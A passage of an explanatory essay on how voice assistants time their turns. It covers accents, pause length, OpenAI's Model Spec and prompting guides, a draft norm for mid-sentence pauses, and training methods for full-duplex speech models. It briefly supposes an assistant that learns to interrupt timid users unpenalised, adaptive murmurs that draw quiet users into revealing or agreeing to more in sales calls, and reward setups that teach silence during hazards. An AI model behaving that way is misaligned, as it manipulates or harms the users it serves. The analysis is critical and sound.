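A developer who chooses human timing still has to decide whose. Suppose Yuki, who grew up in Osaka and now lives in Leeds, asks in English, "Move my dentist's appointment to Thursday", then takes two seconds to find the words "the week after next". Her husband Mark, who has always lived in Leeds, rarely pauses for more than half a second. With a silence limit of 0.8 seconds, the assistant moves Yuki's appointment to this Thursday before she finishes. An endpointer that also uses her words might make the same mistake, because her sentence could have been complete.

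A single default is predictable and requires no information about the user. It also gives everyone the same timing, but the results can differ. Yuki and Mark both get 0.8 seconds, and Yuki ends up with an appointment on the wrong day while Mark does not.

Current systems use nearly the same timing for every speaker, even when given information about the speaker. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave eleven systems profiles of speakers' habits, such as their usual pauses, then swapped each profile for that of someone with opposite habits. On a measure where 0 means no change, the timing of human replies shifted by 0.23 between such speakers, while no system's timing shifted by more than 0.024.

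The best of these systems scored 0.47 out of 1 overall, and its score was 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans. Human timing scored between 0.84 and 0.87 with every group, so people evidently had no such trouble with Indian English.

Yuki may also have to repeat herself because the system recognizes her accent less accurately. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls. Adding accents to the retail calls lowered the agents' success rate by 10 percentage points on average, and adding more realistic turn-taking lowered it by 7. The drop from accents was 18 points for xAI's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and only 1 for Google's. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are rough, but the differences suggest that much of the drop is avoidable.

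When a system doesn't adapt to its users, they have to change how they speak or give up on it. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), one person says a voice assistant would set a timer only after they switched accents. Another, who has an African accent, gave up on a voice assistant after repeated failures.

### A default for each language or region

A default for each language would at least let a Korean assistant murmur more often than an English one. Developers can get such a default without planning it. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) reports that a version of Moshi trained on Japanese conversations seems to have learned Japanese turn-taking habits, including more overlapping speech than the English original.

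However, the recordings may reflect how well the speakers know each other as well as the habits of their language. In *TEIDAN* (2026), a collection of group conversations, English speakers held the floor for longer and Japanese speakers made more short contributions during each other's turns. But the Japanese speakers all worked in the same laboratory, while the English speakers were strangers. A model trained on these recordings might learn how colleagues talk and apply it to everyone in Japan.

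Tests can also hide differences between languages. *IndicFDB* (2026) covers ten Indian languages, partly with natural conversations. In every language, its natural examples of turn-taking include only exchanges where the second person started within half a second and nobody overlapped. If speakers of one language often overlap or reply later, those exchanges are missing from the examples.

A default set by language would not help Yuki, because the English default is the one that cut her off. A default for Japan would require guessing her background, probably from her accent, and then deciding what Japanese timing is. Japanese speakers reply quickly, which suggests answering her sooner, but they also have a reputation for valuing silence, which suggests waiting. Neither shows how long she needs to find an English phrase.

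An accent can suggest where someone learned to speak, but it is a poor guide to how long they pause. Yuki's friend, who has the same accent but has spoken English every day for thirty years, might find a slow assistant condescending. If the assistant set its timing by accent, a neighbour with a Leeds accent who stutters would get no extra time.

Yuki also belongs to more than one community, so a default that suits her in one language could be wrong for her in the other. When she speaks Japanese to the same assistant, she hardly pauses, and a two-second wait after every sentence would feel sluggish.

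### What users in different countries ask for

Researchers have asked people outside the English-speaking world what they want from voice assistants, but seldom about timing. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity*, Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe (2024) asked 71 people in Japan and 64 in the United States to write conversations with an ideal assistant about the weather, the news and a difficult situation with a friend or co-worker.

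The assistant acted without a direct request in 16% of the Japanese conversations and 5% of the American ones. In one Japanese example, the user remarks, "My child has a sports day this weekend, I hope it's sunny," and the assistant gives the forecast. Seaborn and colleagues connect this with *omoiyari* (consideration for others) and *kūki wo yomu* ("reading the air", or sensing what people want without asking).

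These written scripts have no pauses, but they are relevant to when an assistant should take a turn. The remark about sports day isn't a question, so an assistant that speaks only when asked would say nothing.

The assistant took the lead in 71% of the American conversations and 32% of the Japanese ones. It also took its turn without an explicit cue more often in the American conversations (61% against 39%), so it would be a mistake to conclude that Japanese users want initiative and Americans don't. The Americans probably had more experience with voice assistants, and the Japanese group was older, so nationality may not explain all of these differences.

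Preferences can also change with the situation. Seaborn and colleagues cite a study by Huang and Zhang in which British users wanted plain language for transactions and richer language otherwise, while Taiwanese users wanted the reverse. A single style for each country would therefore suit only one of the two situations.

Even people from one region disagree about pauses. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) tested an agent that adjusted its pacing to the context. All the participants had an East Asian cultural background. Some found that the agent's reflective pauses gave them room to think, but others found the pauses frustrating, including one who said, "I forgot what I was going to say next".

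Questionnaires are hard to compare across countries because people may interpret the same question differently. Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces*, translated an English questionnaire about voice assistants and gave it to 185 German and 198 Japanese speakers. The translations worked fairly well overall, but the questions about how flexibly an assistant communicates didn't group together the same way in both samples. If Japanese users rated an assistant as less flexible than German users did, the two groups might have understood flexibility differently.

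### Learning the user's timing

An assistant that adapts to Yuki's timing suits her better than any default would, because speakers of the same language vary so much. After a few conversations, it could learn that she often pauses for two seconds and then continues speaking, without knowing where she comes from. It should learn her timing separately for each language she speaks.

An assistant that learns its timing from a user's pauses can distort that data by interrupting. Suppose the user's first three pauses would last 0.4, 0.6 and 2 seconds. If the assistant starts speaking after 0.8 seconds of silence, it cuts off the third. If it then averages only the completed pauses, it gets 0.5 seconds and may shorten its wait.

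An assistant that copies a user's timing can mistake the effect of its own long answers for the user's habit. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) reports that second-language learners took an average of 0.61 seconds to start speaking after an AI, compared with 0.32 seconds after a human partner. They probably took longer because the AI's turns were longer and contained more information. An assistant that treated these delays as a personal trait might slow down when it should be giving shorter answers.

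Adaptation can also go wrong when the user is timid. If the assistant cuts in, Mark talks over it, while Yuki stops talking and doesn't correct it. A system that learns to avoid arguments or finish conversations quickly could start interrupting Yuki more often because it isn't penalized for doing so. The recordings would then show smooth changes of speaker despite the interruptions. To prevent this, the developer would have to count an abandoned sentence as a failure even when the user doesn't complain.

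An assistant can also exploit quiet people by drawing them out. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) cites research in which backchannels that adapted to the speaker encouraged less talkative people to take a more active part. That would help Yuki in an English lesson, but in a sales call it might get her to reveal or agree to more than she intended. *Voice Agents* notes that timing and backchannels can affect what users are willing to say or authorise. The danger to timid speakers is still hypothetical, and it depends on what the system gains from a longer conversation.

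Matching human timing is harder for a shared kitchen speaker. If Yuki needs the speaker to wait 2.2 seconds before replying and Mark needs 0.6, a system that learns one value for the household might settle on 1.4. It would still cut Yuki off, and Mark would wait 0.8 seconds longer than he needs to. Separate profiles would avoid this, but the speaker would have to recognise their voices and would have no profile for a visitor.

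### Letting the user decide

If users control the setting, the assistant doesn't have to guess about accent or nationality. OpenAI says people can ask ChatGPT to slow down, or to stay quiet and listen. Yuki could say, "Give me more time," and her request would give the assistant a reason to wait.

The people who most need such a setting may be the least likely to use it. Yuki has to know it exists, ask for it in her second language, and finish her request before the assistant cuts in. If she is timid, she may blame her English rather than the assistant. She also can't be expected to know she needs 2.2 seconds. Even then, a spoken request may not work, since speech models often fail to follow instructions about turn-taking.

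A mixture of these options is probably best. The assistant can use the speaker's language to decide where to put listening sounds, but it shouldn't use accent to decide how long to wait. If Yuki resumes after the assistant has cut her off, it should automatically wait longer for the rest of the conversation. It should be slower to shorten its wait, because her silence may only mean that she has given up.

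Yuki should be able to override or reset the timing the assistant has learned. Mark can ask for quicker answers, and the kitchen speaker should use the timing of whichever of them is talking. When it can't tell who is talking, it should use Yuki's timing, because waiting an extra second and a half is less of a problem for Mark than missing a dentist's appointment is for her.

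## How can a timing norm be written down?

Giving Yuki more time is hard to write down as a rule, because the rule has to specify how much more time she should get and when the extra time should end. OpenAI has published two kinds of document that try to describe conduct like this: a general statement of how its models should behave, and prompting guides for companies that build voice products.

### The voice clauses in the Model Spec

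OpenAI's Model Spec states timing norms in general terms. The October 2025 version has a section on audio and video conversations (OpenAI, 2025). Under its clause "Handle interruptions gracefully", an assistant that a user interrupts by accident should "carry on where the conversation last left off" and try not to restart its whole answer.

In OpenAI's example, the assistant is explaining what colours the sky can be when the user calls out, "See you later, Terry!" The assistant stops to listen. When the user apologises and asks it to continue, it picks up at cloudy days. Going back to the clear blue sky would break the rule.

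The clause applies only after the assistant has stopped, so it doesn't settle whether a goodbye to Terry was a good reason to stop. The example is also easy, because the user explains what happened and asks for more. If the user said goodbye to Terry and then went quiet, the assistant would have to choose between resuming after a second and waiting to be asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many new examples in a later version have such obvious answers that they teach nothing about difficult cases, and this older example has the same weakness.

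Two other clauses deal with the length of spoken answers, which affects timing because a long answer delays the user's turn. OpenAI wants answers to be a reasonable length for speech and to suit the question. Its model answer on how similar humans and chimpanzees are has 47 words, or about 20 seconds of speech. Its answer on the causes of the First World War, which the user wanted in detail, has about 180 words and would take over a minute. If someone asks what to consider when planning a birthday party, the assistant should mention a few things and offer the full list. A clear, standalone question should usually get an answer without a follow-up question, so the user doesn't have to speak again to get a simple fact.

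Another rule forbids the assistant to change the way it speaks during a conversation unless the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's examples concern accents and voices. An assistant talking about Mount Everest shouldn't adopt a Nepalese accent. It is unclear whether the rule also covers pace. If it does, an assistant that noticed Yuki's long pauses couldn't slow its speech until she asked. It could probably still wait longer before speaking, since that wouldn't really change how it speaks.

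The voice section has no rule on how long to wait, when the assistant may interrupt, or whether its timing should depend on the user's culture. One reason may be that the Spec represents a conversation as a list of messages, each with a sender, content and a few settings, including whether the assistant is handing back control. Messages have no start times, so the format can't show a two-second pause or an "mhm" in the middle of someone's sentence. In the example with Terry, the assistant's pause appears as a stage direction in brackets.

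In another of the Spec's examples, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes on a video call, and the assistant should ask what they like instead of guessing a cuisine from their clothes. The same reasoning suggests that it shouldn't use someone's accent to guess how long they pause.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes made on 18 August 2026, which cover subjects such as teenagers and false premises. The notes don't mention a voice clause, though they refer to "a few other small changes" that could include one. A larger revision followed on 29 October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a default on following relevant social norms. The revision may have removed the voice clauses too, since OpenAI had earlier listed voice conversation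 under style. The new default could apply to timing, but someone would still have to decide whether the relevant norms for Yuki are those of Osaka or Leeds.

### What OpenAI tells developers

The prompting guides contain more about timing. A prompt here means the written instructions that a developer gives the model before the user speaks.

OpenAI advises developers using its Realtime models, which work in turns, to replace broad guidance such as "be helpful" with rules that have a trigger, an action and exceptions. It warns that voice agents tend to respond to whatever they hear, so a developer can give the model a tool that does nothing. When the model hears a television, hold music or a side conversation, it calls the tool and the turn ends without a spoken reply. OpenAI also suggests telling the model not to say "Take your time" or "I'm here" after calling the tool.

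OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* has separate instructions for listening sounds, for yielding to the user and for interrupting the user. Two of its sample prompts set opposite timing. One is for a Hindi tutor that allows for long pauses, false starts and self-corrections, and waits until the learner asks how it sounded or is ready to go on. The other is for a debate partner that starts objecting as soon as it can identify the user's claim, without waiting for a pause, but stops if the user says "wait".

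Both prompts tie the assistant's turn to an event instead of a number of seconds, so they can suit fast and slow speakers. But under the tutor prompt, a learner who is stuck and too shy to say so could wait indefinitely.

The sample prompts also vary in how often the assistant makes listening sounds. A fitness coach should make roughly eight to twelve in half a minute, about two to three times as many as the avatar in *TANDE*, whose murmurs one participant called dishonest. A fractions tutor should stay mostly silent, and its occasional "mm-hm" should not hint at whether the answer is right, because a pupil could easily take it for "correct".

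OpenAI suggests letting an assistant that sometimes needs to interrupt do so only when that "materially improves the exchange", for instance by preventing a major misunderstanding. This addresses a question the 2025 voice section left open, but the model still has to decide what counts as a material improvement.

OpenAI's advice on fillers differs between the guides. It advises Realtime developers to avoid "Hmm" and "Let me think" and to have the assistant describe what it is doing, as in "I'll check that order now." In one GPT-Live sample prompt, however, it instructs a brainstorming partner to use "little thinking pauses". The products differ, but the Realtime advice is more honest.

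OpenAI warns that prompt instructions can encourage GPT-Live to yield but can't precisely control when it stops speaking. If a product requires silence, the developer should enforce it in the software that plays the audio.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on rules of action. Good character might well make an assistant a patient listener, but a tester would still need a more specific standard to judge whether a reply came too soon.

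### Which instruction should win

An assistant's timing can depend on four things, and they can conflict.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Company default | Don't reply to half a sentence |
| Developer's instruction | Give language learners time to think |
| User's request | "Give me more time" |
| Inference from behaviour | Yuki has twice carried on after a two-second pause |

In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Neither developers nor users can change the rules at the top. Developers' instructions come next, then users'. Many of OpenAI's own rules are only defaults. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, while hints such as the context or the user's history can also override a "guideline". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a user-level default because it shouldn't change unless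 someone asks, while tone is a guideline. Mowshowitz found this order essentially unchanged in the October 2026 version.

The 2025 clauses on interruptions and length are guidelines, and the rule against changing how the assistant speaks is a user-level default. How long to wait should also be a guideline, because a user's earlier pauses are good evidence of how long they need. A rule against acting on half a sentence should be harder to override. An assistant that learns Mark talks fast shouldn't start finishing his sentences unless he asks it to.

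The assistant's inferences should therefore override the company's default wait, but not a user's request. If Yuki asks for more time and then answers quickly for ten minutes because the questions are easy, the assistant shouldn't quietly take the extra time away. In a passage from the new Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns against treating a prediction of what users might decide as a decision they have already made.

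Conflicts between users and developers are harder. If a restaurant tells its phone assistant to keep calls short and a caller says, "Hang on, I'm finding my diary," the assistant should wait. The Spec ranks developers above users, so a literal reading would let the assistant hurry the caller. But the Spec requires the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the restaurant presumably wants the booking. In a timed speaking exam, extra time would defeat the purpose of the test, so the developer's limit should stand. Developers could avoid confusion by marking which timing instructions are requirements and letting users change the rest.

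Two users' timing requests can also conflict. Under the Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same authority. If Yuki asks the kitchen speaker for more time at breakfast and Mark asks it for quicker answers at lunch, Mark's request could cancel hers. A timing request should apply only to the person who made it.

A request can also cover less than its wording suggests. If a user says "stop talking" while the assistant is changing a booking, OpenAI advises developers to stop the speech but let the change continue, because cancelling the change is a separate request. If a user says "don't interrupt me" and then says they plan to throw water on burning oil, the assistant should still interrupt, because hardly anyone making that request would mean it to cover a fire.

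### Too vague and too exact

Testers can't use a norm like "respond naturally" to settle a disagreement about an assistant's timing. If the assistant starts talking just before the user finishes, one of Hilton's "high-intensity" listeners might find this friendly, and a "low-intensity" listener might find it rude. A company could average many people's ratings, but then the score could change with the choice of raters even if the assistant's behavior stayed the same.

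OpenAI lists "Respond naturally in the user's language" as an instruction that is too broad, because a model may take an accent or a stray foreign word as a reason to switch languages. OpenAI similarly argues that if the whole Spec were just "be helpful and safe", people could not debate where the limits should be, and the model would set them.

Anyone with a recording can check whether an assistant follows a norm like "wait 800 ms", but the assistant can comply perfectly and still treat people badly.

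| What the user says | Silence | Result of an 800 ms wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mark: "Set a timer for... ten minutes" | 0.5 s | Works |
| Yuki: "Move my dentist's appointment to Thursday... the week after next" | 2 s | Cuts her off |
| Someone reading a card: "oh two oh, seven nine four six..." | 5 s | Cuts them off |
| Mark: "What time is it?" | He has finished | Replies 0.6 s later than people typically do |

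Raising the limit to 5.2 seconds would let the person with the card finish, but Mark would have to wait more than five seconds to find out the time, so no single limit works for all four.

### A norm for a pause in mid-sentence

The draft below covers one situation, a user who stops partway through a sentence. Its numbers are proposals that tests with users should correct.

- Situation: The user has the floor and has gone silent, and what they have said is unfinished. The sentence may lack a necessary part, a number may lack digits, or the last sound may be "um" or a drawn-out word.
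- Desired act: Stay silent and do nothing with the unfinished words. One quiet "mhm" is fine. Reply once the user finishes or asks for help. If the silence reaches ten seconds, or twice the longest pause from which this user has already resumed, whichever is longer, ask for the rest once in a few words. Then go back to waiting.
- Exceptions: Speak at once to warn of a danger that can't wait. If the user has turned to talk to someone else, don't ask for the rest until they come back.
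- User override: "Give me more time" cancels the ten-second question. "Help me if I get stuck" brings it forward to three seconds. "Answer faster" shortens the wait only after finished sentences. Each request applies to the person who made it until they change it. Users can also make these choices on a screen.
- Acceptable errors: The assistant takes the floor in no more than 2 of every 100 such pauses, except for permitted warnings and questions. For the tenth of users who pause longest, the limit is 5. After a finished request, it starts to reply within 1.5 seconds at least 95 times in 100.

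The ten-second question sets the time limit that the phone-number norm lacked, and it also helps a learner who is too shy to ask. Someone who often pauses for six seconds would get twelve seconds before the question.

The first error limit is based on how often a user might put up with being cut off. If someone pauses mid-sentence five times in a conversation, they will get through about 90% of conversations (0.98⁵) without being cut off at a 2% error rate per pause, and 77% at a 5% rate. The separate limit for people who pause longest stops a company from meeting the average limit while cutting those people off too often. The limit on slow replies is necessary because an assistant could otherwise avoid cutting anyone off by never speaking.

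Current systems may fall far short of these limits. At the HiThink Turn detector's 23% error rate, a user who pauses five times per conversation would finish only 27% of conversations without being cut off, though the pauses in that benchmark may be harder than everyday ones.

OpenAI pairs many of its rules with one response that complies and one that doesn't, preferably for a case near the boundary. The draft norm could have examples like these:

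| Case | Complies | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads out "oh two oh, seven nine four six" and is silent for six seconds | Says nothing | Says the number seems too short |
| The same silence lasts for half a minute | Asks once for the last digits | Asks every ten seconds |
| The user says "I'd like a table for", then "See you later, Terry!" | Waits for the user to come back | Asks "For how many?" while the user is still talking to Terry |
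| With oil on fire, the user says "I'll throw some water on the" and stops | Says "No water, put the lid on" | Waits for the rest of the sentence |

Yuki's request about her dentist's appointment falls just outside the norm, because her words before the pause could be a whole sentence. A second rule can limit the damage by having the assistant ask for confirmation before it changes a user's data, as OpenAI advises Realtime developers. If the assistant asked "This Thursday?", it would still interrupt Yuki, but she could correct the date before it changed the appointment.

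OpenAI recommends keeping voice prompts short, and the draft is too long for one. The situation, the desired act and the exceptions would fit in a few sentences. A timer in the developer's software could trigger the ten-second question, and the error limits belong in the test for deciding whether the product is ready. A model might still not follow the shorter prompt.

A more capable model might need even less of the text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Such a model could probably recognise an unfinished sentence without a list of signs. It would still need the error limits, because they set how many interruptions Yuki should have to put up with so that Mark gets a faster answer. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs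 between values.

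## How can a timing norm be trained?

Speech models often fail to follow instructions about turn-taking, so putting the draft norm for a mid-sentence pause into a prompt may not help much. A developer who wants an assistant to wait while Yuki looks for the words "the week after next" probably has to train it to wait. Training usually starts with the model imitating recorded or invented conversations. The developer can then correct the model's timing by comparing or scoring its replies.

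### Recorded conversations

A model that listens while it talks learns best from recordings with each person on a separate channel, because the developer can tell who made which sound when two people overlap. The developer treats one channel as the user and the other as the assistant, and trains the model to predict what comes next on the assistant's channel.

Much of this material is telephone conversation. Switchboard has 2,438 English calls totalling about 259 hours, and the Fisher collection is about eight times as long. *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that these two and a newer collection, Candor, pair strangers and give them a topic. None of the speakers is acting as a tutor, a travel agent or an assistant.

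Imitation training treats whatever the chosen speaker did as correct, so if that person interrupted a story, the model is trained to predict an interruption at that point. Most overlaps are probably harmless, but the recordings don't mark which ones the other person minded.

Imitation also gives little weight to the moments that matter. A model that decides every 80 ms whether to speak makes about 62 decisions during a five-second pause. If it predicts silence correctly 61 times and starts speaking once, it scores well on that pause but still interrupts the user.

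The content of the calls is also a problem. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that casual chat between equals is poor training for an assistant that has to follow instructions, and that this is one reason full-duplex models reason less well than turn-based ones. They also use Seamless Interaction, a collection of face-to-face conversations with more questions and answers. Mixing sources may be unavoidable, since *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) found that neither of its two kinds of training dialogue taught both good content and good turn-taking by itself.

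### Inventing conversations for a role

Kim and colleagues' method, DuplexGen, makes up for the missing roles by generating dialogues in which the assistant's timing suits its job. They chose three cooperative tasks (tutoring, planning and interviewing) and three competitive ones (negotiation, persuasion and social chats with some rivalry in them). The method works like this:

1. A language model rewrites a written dialogue as speech, adding fillers and false starts to the user's lines.
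2. Rules and a language model mark the places in the user's turn where a listener might plausibly do something, such as the end of a clause or a hesitation.
3. People read the dialogue up to each of these places, without seeing what comes next, and choose whether the assistant should listen, murmur or take the floor.
4. A language model learns to predict how people's choices divide. If three out of five would listen, one would murmur and one would take the floor, the target is 60%, 20% and 20%.
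5. The trained model goes through new dialogues for the same task and inserts murmurs and changes of speaker.

The judgements came from 248 English speakers in the United States and Britain, with five people judging each sample. The judges chose to have the assistant take the floor 5.6 percentage points more often in competitive tasks than in cooperative ones, and murmur 5.3 points more often in cooperative tasks. For a mid-sized language model given only a prompt, these differences were about one point. After the model was trained on Switchboard and then on the judgements, they were 5.2 points for taking the floor and 6.2 for murmuring.

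Both kinds of training seem to be needed. In social chats, the same model's mismatch with people's choices (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.75 after training on Switchboard alone, 0.78 after training on the judgements alone and 0.39 after both. With only a prompt, it was 0.49. Kim and colleagues write that Switchboard alone always did worse than their judgements alone, which is true of most of their results but not this one.

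To check the result in speech, they generated 1,623 hours of audio and trained a separate version of the full-duplex model PersonaPlex for each task. Listeners rated the naturalness of these versions' turn-taking 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for ordinary PersonaPlex and 3.48 for the older model Moshi. The advantage over ordinary PersonaPlex was 0.38 points in tutoring and zero in interviews.

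These ratings don't show that listeners liked the fit between timing and role, because the extra training might have made the turn-taking better in general. Playing people a tutoring session with the negotiator's timing would test that. The original judgements also came from text, so nobody heard a pause or a falling pitch. A reader who saw "Move my dentist's appointment to Thursday" couldn't tell that Yuki was still looking for words.

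In the spoken test, another copy of PersonaPlex simulated the user. Kim and colleagues had considered using OpenAI's real-time model instead, but it stopped talking every time the assistant murmured.

### Teaching a model to listen while it talks

How a model represents time partly determines what a developer can train. Much of this work builds on Moshi, which *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* describes as handling 17 tokens at each 80 ms step. Eight encode the user's sound, eight encode Moshi's own voice, and one is text, or padding when no new text is due. Since the text largely determines when Moshi speaks, later researchers have changed its timing by training only its choice of text tokens.

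Moshi was trained on 7 million hours of audio, then on the Fisher phone calls, then on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation. PersonaPlex starts from Moshi and adds control over the model's role and voice, which takes far less data. *PersonaPlex* (2026) reports a score of 4.48 for playing customer-service roles when the model is trained on the full dataset and 4.20 when it is trained on a quarter of it, compared with 1.75 for Moshi.

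Several methods from 2026 start with a model that only takes turns. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts one such model, Qwen3-Omni, by training it on long conversations made by joining ready-made exchanges. The user interrupts the model at half of the joins, speaks as soon as it finishes at 30%, and speaks after a silence at 20%. Because decisions to start or stop speaking are rare, each has a weight of 20 in training, while each padding token has a weight of 0.05, so one decision to reply counts as much as 400 padding tokens, or 32 seconds of silence.

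This weighting discourages the model from always staying silent, but it should also make it eager. Suppose that at some point in a pause, there is a 1% chance that a reply should start in the next 80 ms. A model that learned the weighted data perfectly would put the chance at

(20 × 0.01) / (20 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 80%.

That may partly explain why the converted model took the floor in 79% of the mid-turn pauses in a benchmark. The training conversations also had no joins where a user stops mid-sentence and then continues. When the model decided every 1,040 ms instead of every 80 ms, it took the floor in only 38% of the pauses, but its average delay before a reply rose from 0.52 to 1.38 seconds. This is the same trade-off between interruptions and delay that a silence timer has, although the model doesn't use one.

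In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to limit the assistant's options at each moment. While the assistant is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor. They left the weights of Qwen3-Omni unchanged and trained small additions to it, which took about 30 hours on a single processor. Of the open full-duplex systems they compared, theirs was the least likely to take the floor when a user paused, and it murmured the most.

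A converted model also needs to stay coherent when it fails to stop for an interruption. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented interruptions, including follow-up questions about a phrase the assistant had just said. One version mixed the user's speech into the stream the model was using to produce its reply. It answered questions better than a version that kept the user's speech separate, but if it kept talking through an interruption, the user's words could turn the rest of its sentence into nonsense. The separate version mostly avoided this problem.

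### Better- and worse-timed replies

Once a model can hold a conversation, its mistakes become useful training data. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (2025), Wu, Mazaré and colleagues let members of the public talk to Moshi about anything they liked, then turned the conversations into pairs of replies.

Suppose Yuki had been one of them, and Moshi had answered during her two-second pause. The worse reply in the pair would be Moshi's original answer at its original time. The better reply would start after "the week after next", using the same words if they still fit and new ones written by a language model if they didn't. If Moshi had instead said nothing after she finished, the silence would be the worse reply and a newly written answer the better one.

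To find the mistakes, a language model scored each reply for interruption and unresponsiveness as well as safety and accuracy. A program also checked the timestamps, because language models can't always judge times reliably. Wu and colleagues deleted the users' audio for privacy and had a synthetic voice speak the same words at the same times. This preserves Yuki's pause but loses anything in her voice that might have shown she hadn't finished.

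The training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. It minimises

−log σ(β(b − w)),

where b and w are the changes in the log-probability of the better and worse replies since training began, each divided by the length of the reply. β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as b pulls ahead of w. Wu and colleagues used only the text tokens, because including the sound made training unstable.

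The pairs greatly affected how much speech the model produced. The table shows how many words it generated before producing 20 padding tokens.

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.8 |
| Moshi cut the user off | 16,177 | 26.1 |
| Moshi failed to answer | 72,223 | 88.5 |
| Both of these | 88,400 | 87.0 |
| Final mix, including errors of content | 93,490 | 51.4 |

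Training the model against silence made it talk more than four times as long. The logs contained more than four unanswered users for every interrupted one, so training on every timing mistake taught the model to keep talking. Wu and colleagues used fewer of the unanswered cases in the final training mix, but still adjusted the padding by hand before letting people talk to the model.

The trained model answered more questions correctly (39.2% against 36.1%) and did better on safety tests. Raters preferred it in conversations of about 30 seconds, but results were more mixed in longer ones. The raters worked from transcripts, and none of these scores measures interruptions. The experiment therefore shows that training on timing pairs changes a model's behaviour, but not that the model would interrupt Yuki less often.

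### Rewarding the timing itself

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at responding to the same moment in a conversation, and a program scores each one. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) used this method to train new versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex. They took short clips from the Fisher and Seamless Interaction datasets and gave each kind of clip its own reward.

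| What happens in the clip | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| A speaker pauses and carries on | Staying silent throughout |
| A speaker finishes a turn | Starting to speak soon afterwards |
| A speaker talks while the other person murmurs | Murmuring where that person did, without taking the floor |
| A speaker interrupts | Replying soon after the interruption ends |

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a clip with a pause. It stays quiet in three, which score 1 each, and speaks in the fourth, which scores 0. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each quiet attempt is 0.25/0.433, or 0.58, standard deviations above average, and the fourth is 1.73 below. Training makes the quiet attempts more likely and the fourth less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits the change.

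These are the results for the versions trained on Seamless Interaction, with the originals for comparison.

| Model | Took the floor in a pause | Took the floor after a finished turn | Delay (s) | Murmurs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 44.5% | 73.9% | 0.162 | 0.074 |
| Moshi, trained | 30.7% | 95.8% | 0.160 | 0.101 |
| PersonaPlex | 48.2% | 95.8% | 0.219 | 0.046 |
| PersonaPlex, trained | 35.0% | 97.5% | 0.086 | 0.112 |

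Both models became better at both waiting and answering, which changing the length of a timer could not achieve. But the trained PersonaPlex still took the floor in more than a third of the pauses, far above the draft norm's 2% limit.

Rewarding a model for good timing can make what it says worse. *ASPIRin* (2026) tried to prevent this by reducing the model's choice to speaking or staying silent while it learned timing, but Ohashi and colleagues report that its replies to interruptions still lost some quality. When they trained Moshi, they also had a language model score the content of its replies. Without that score, the rating of Moshi's replies after interruptions dropped from 3.58 to 3.05 out of 5, which was lower than before any training.

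Li and colleagues keep the words and the timing apart in another way. They train an assistant to follow instructions first, then reward it only in short stretches around a change of speaker, a murmur or an interruption. Their reward for starting a turn is

exp(−τ²/2σ²),

where τ is how much earlier or later the model starts than the person in the recording, and σ sets how forgiving the reward is. With a σ of 0.3 seconds, a start at the same moment earns 1, a start 0.3 seconds off earns 0.61 and a start 0.6 seconds off earns 0.14. The model also loses points if it talks for too long after an interruption. Li and colleagues report better timing with little change in reasoning.

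The two rewards imply different norms. Ohashi and colleagues reward a faster answer whatever the question was, while Li and colleagues reward an answer at the moment when one particular person gave it. If that person hesitated because the answer was no, the model gets the highest reward by hesitating too. It therefore still learns human habits through the reward, even though it is no longer imitating the recording word by word.

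### When the reward is too narrow

An assistant that never speaks gets the highest score on every clip with a pause. Ohashi and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out one kind of training clip, using the version of Moshi trained on Fisher. With all four kinds, the model took the floor in 42% of natural pauses and answered finished turns after 0.12 seconds. Without the clips of finished turns, it took the floor in only 29% of pauses, but its delay rose to 0.30 seconds. Without the clips of pauses, it answered after 0.05 seconds but took the floor in 74% of pauses, more than the untrained model did. The version trained without finished turns still had the rewards for murmurs and interruptions, which may be why it became slow but not completely silent.

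Neither method rewards a model for speaking up unasked. Peng and colleagues tested versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex with extra turn-taking training, probably the ones trained with these methods, and found that they spoke after even fewer hazards than the originals. Little useful behaviour was lost, because the originals had hardly reacted to hazards. Still, training on a clip in which silence always earns the highest reward teaches a model to keep quiet even while someone reaches for the water.

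The clips also leave out the longest pauses, because Ohashi and colleagues' program treats any silence above a set length as the end of an utterance. The model is therefore trained on brief hesitations, which don't include the long pause of someone tilting a business card towards the light. A developer who wanted to meet the draft norm's separate limit for slow speakers would have to find such pauses and add them to the training data.

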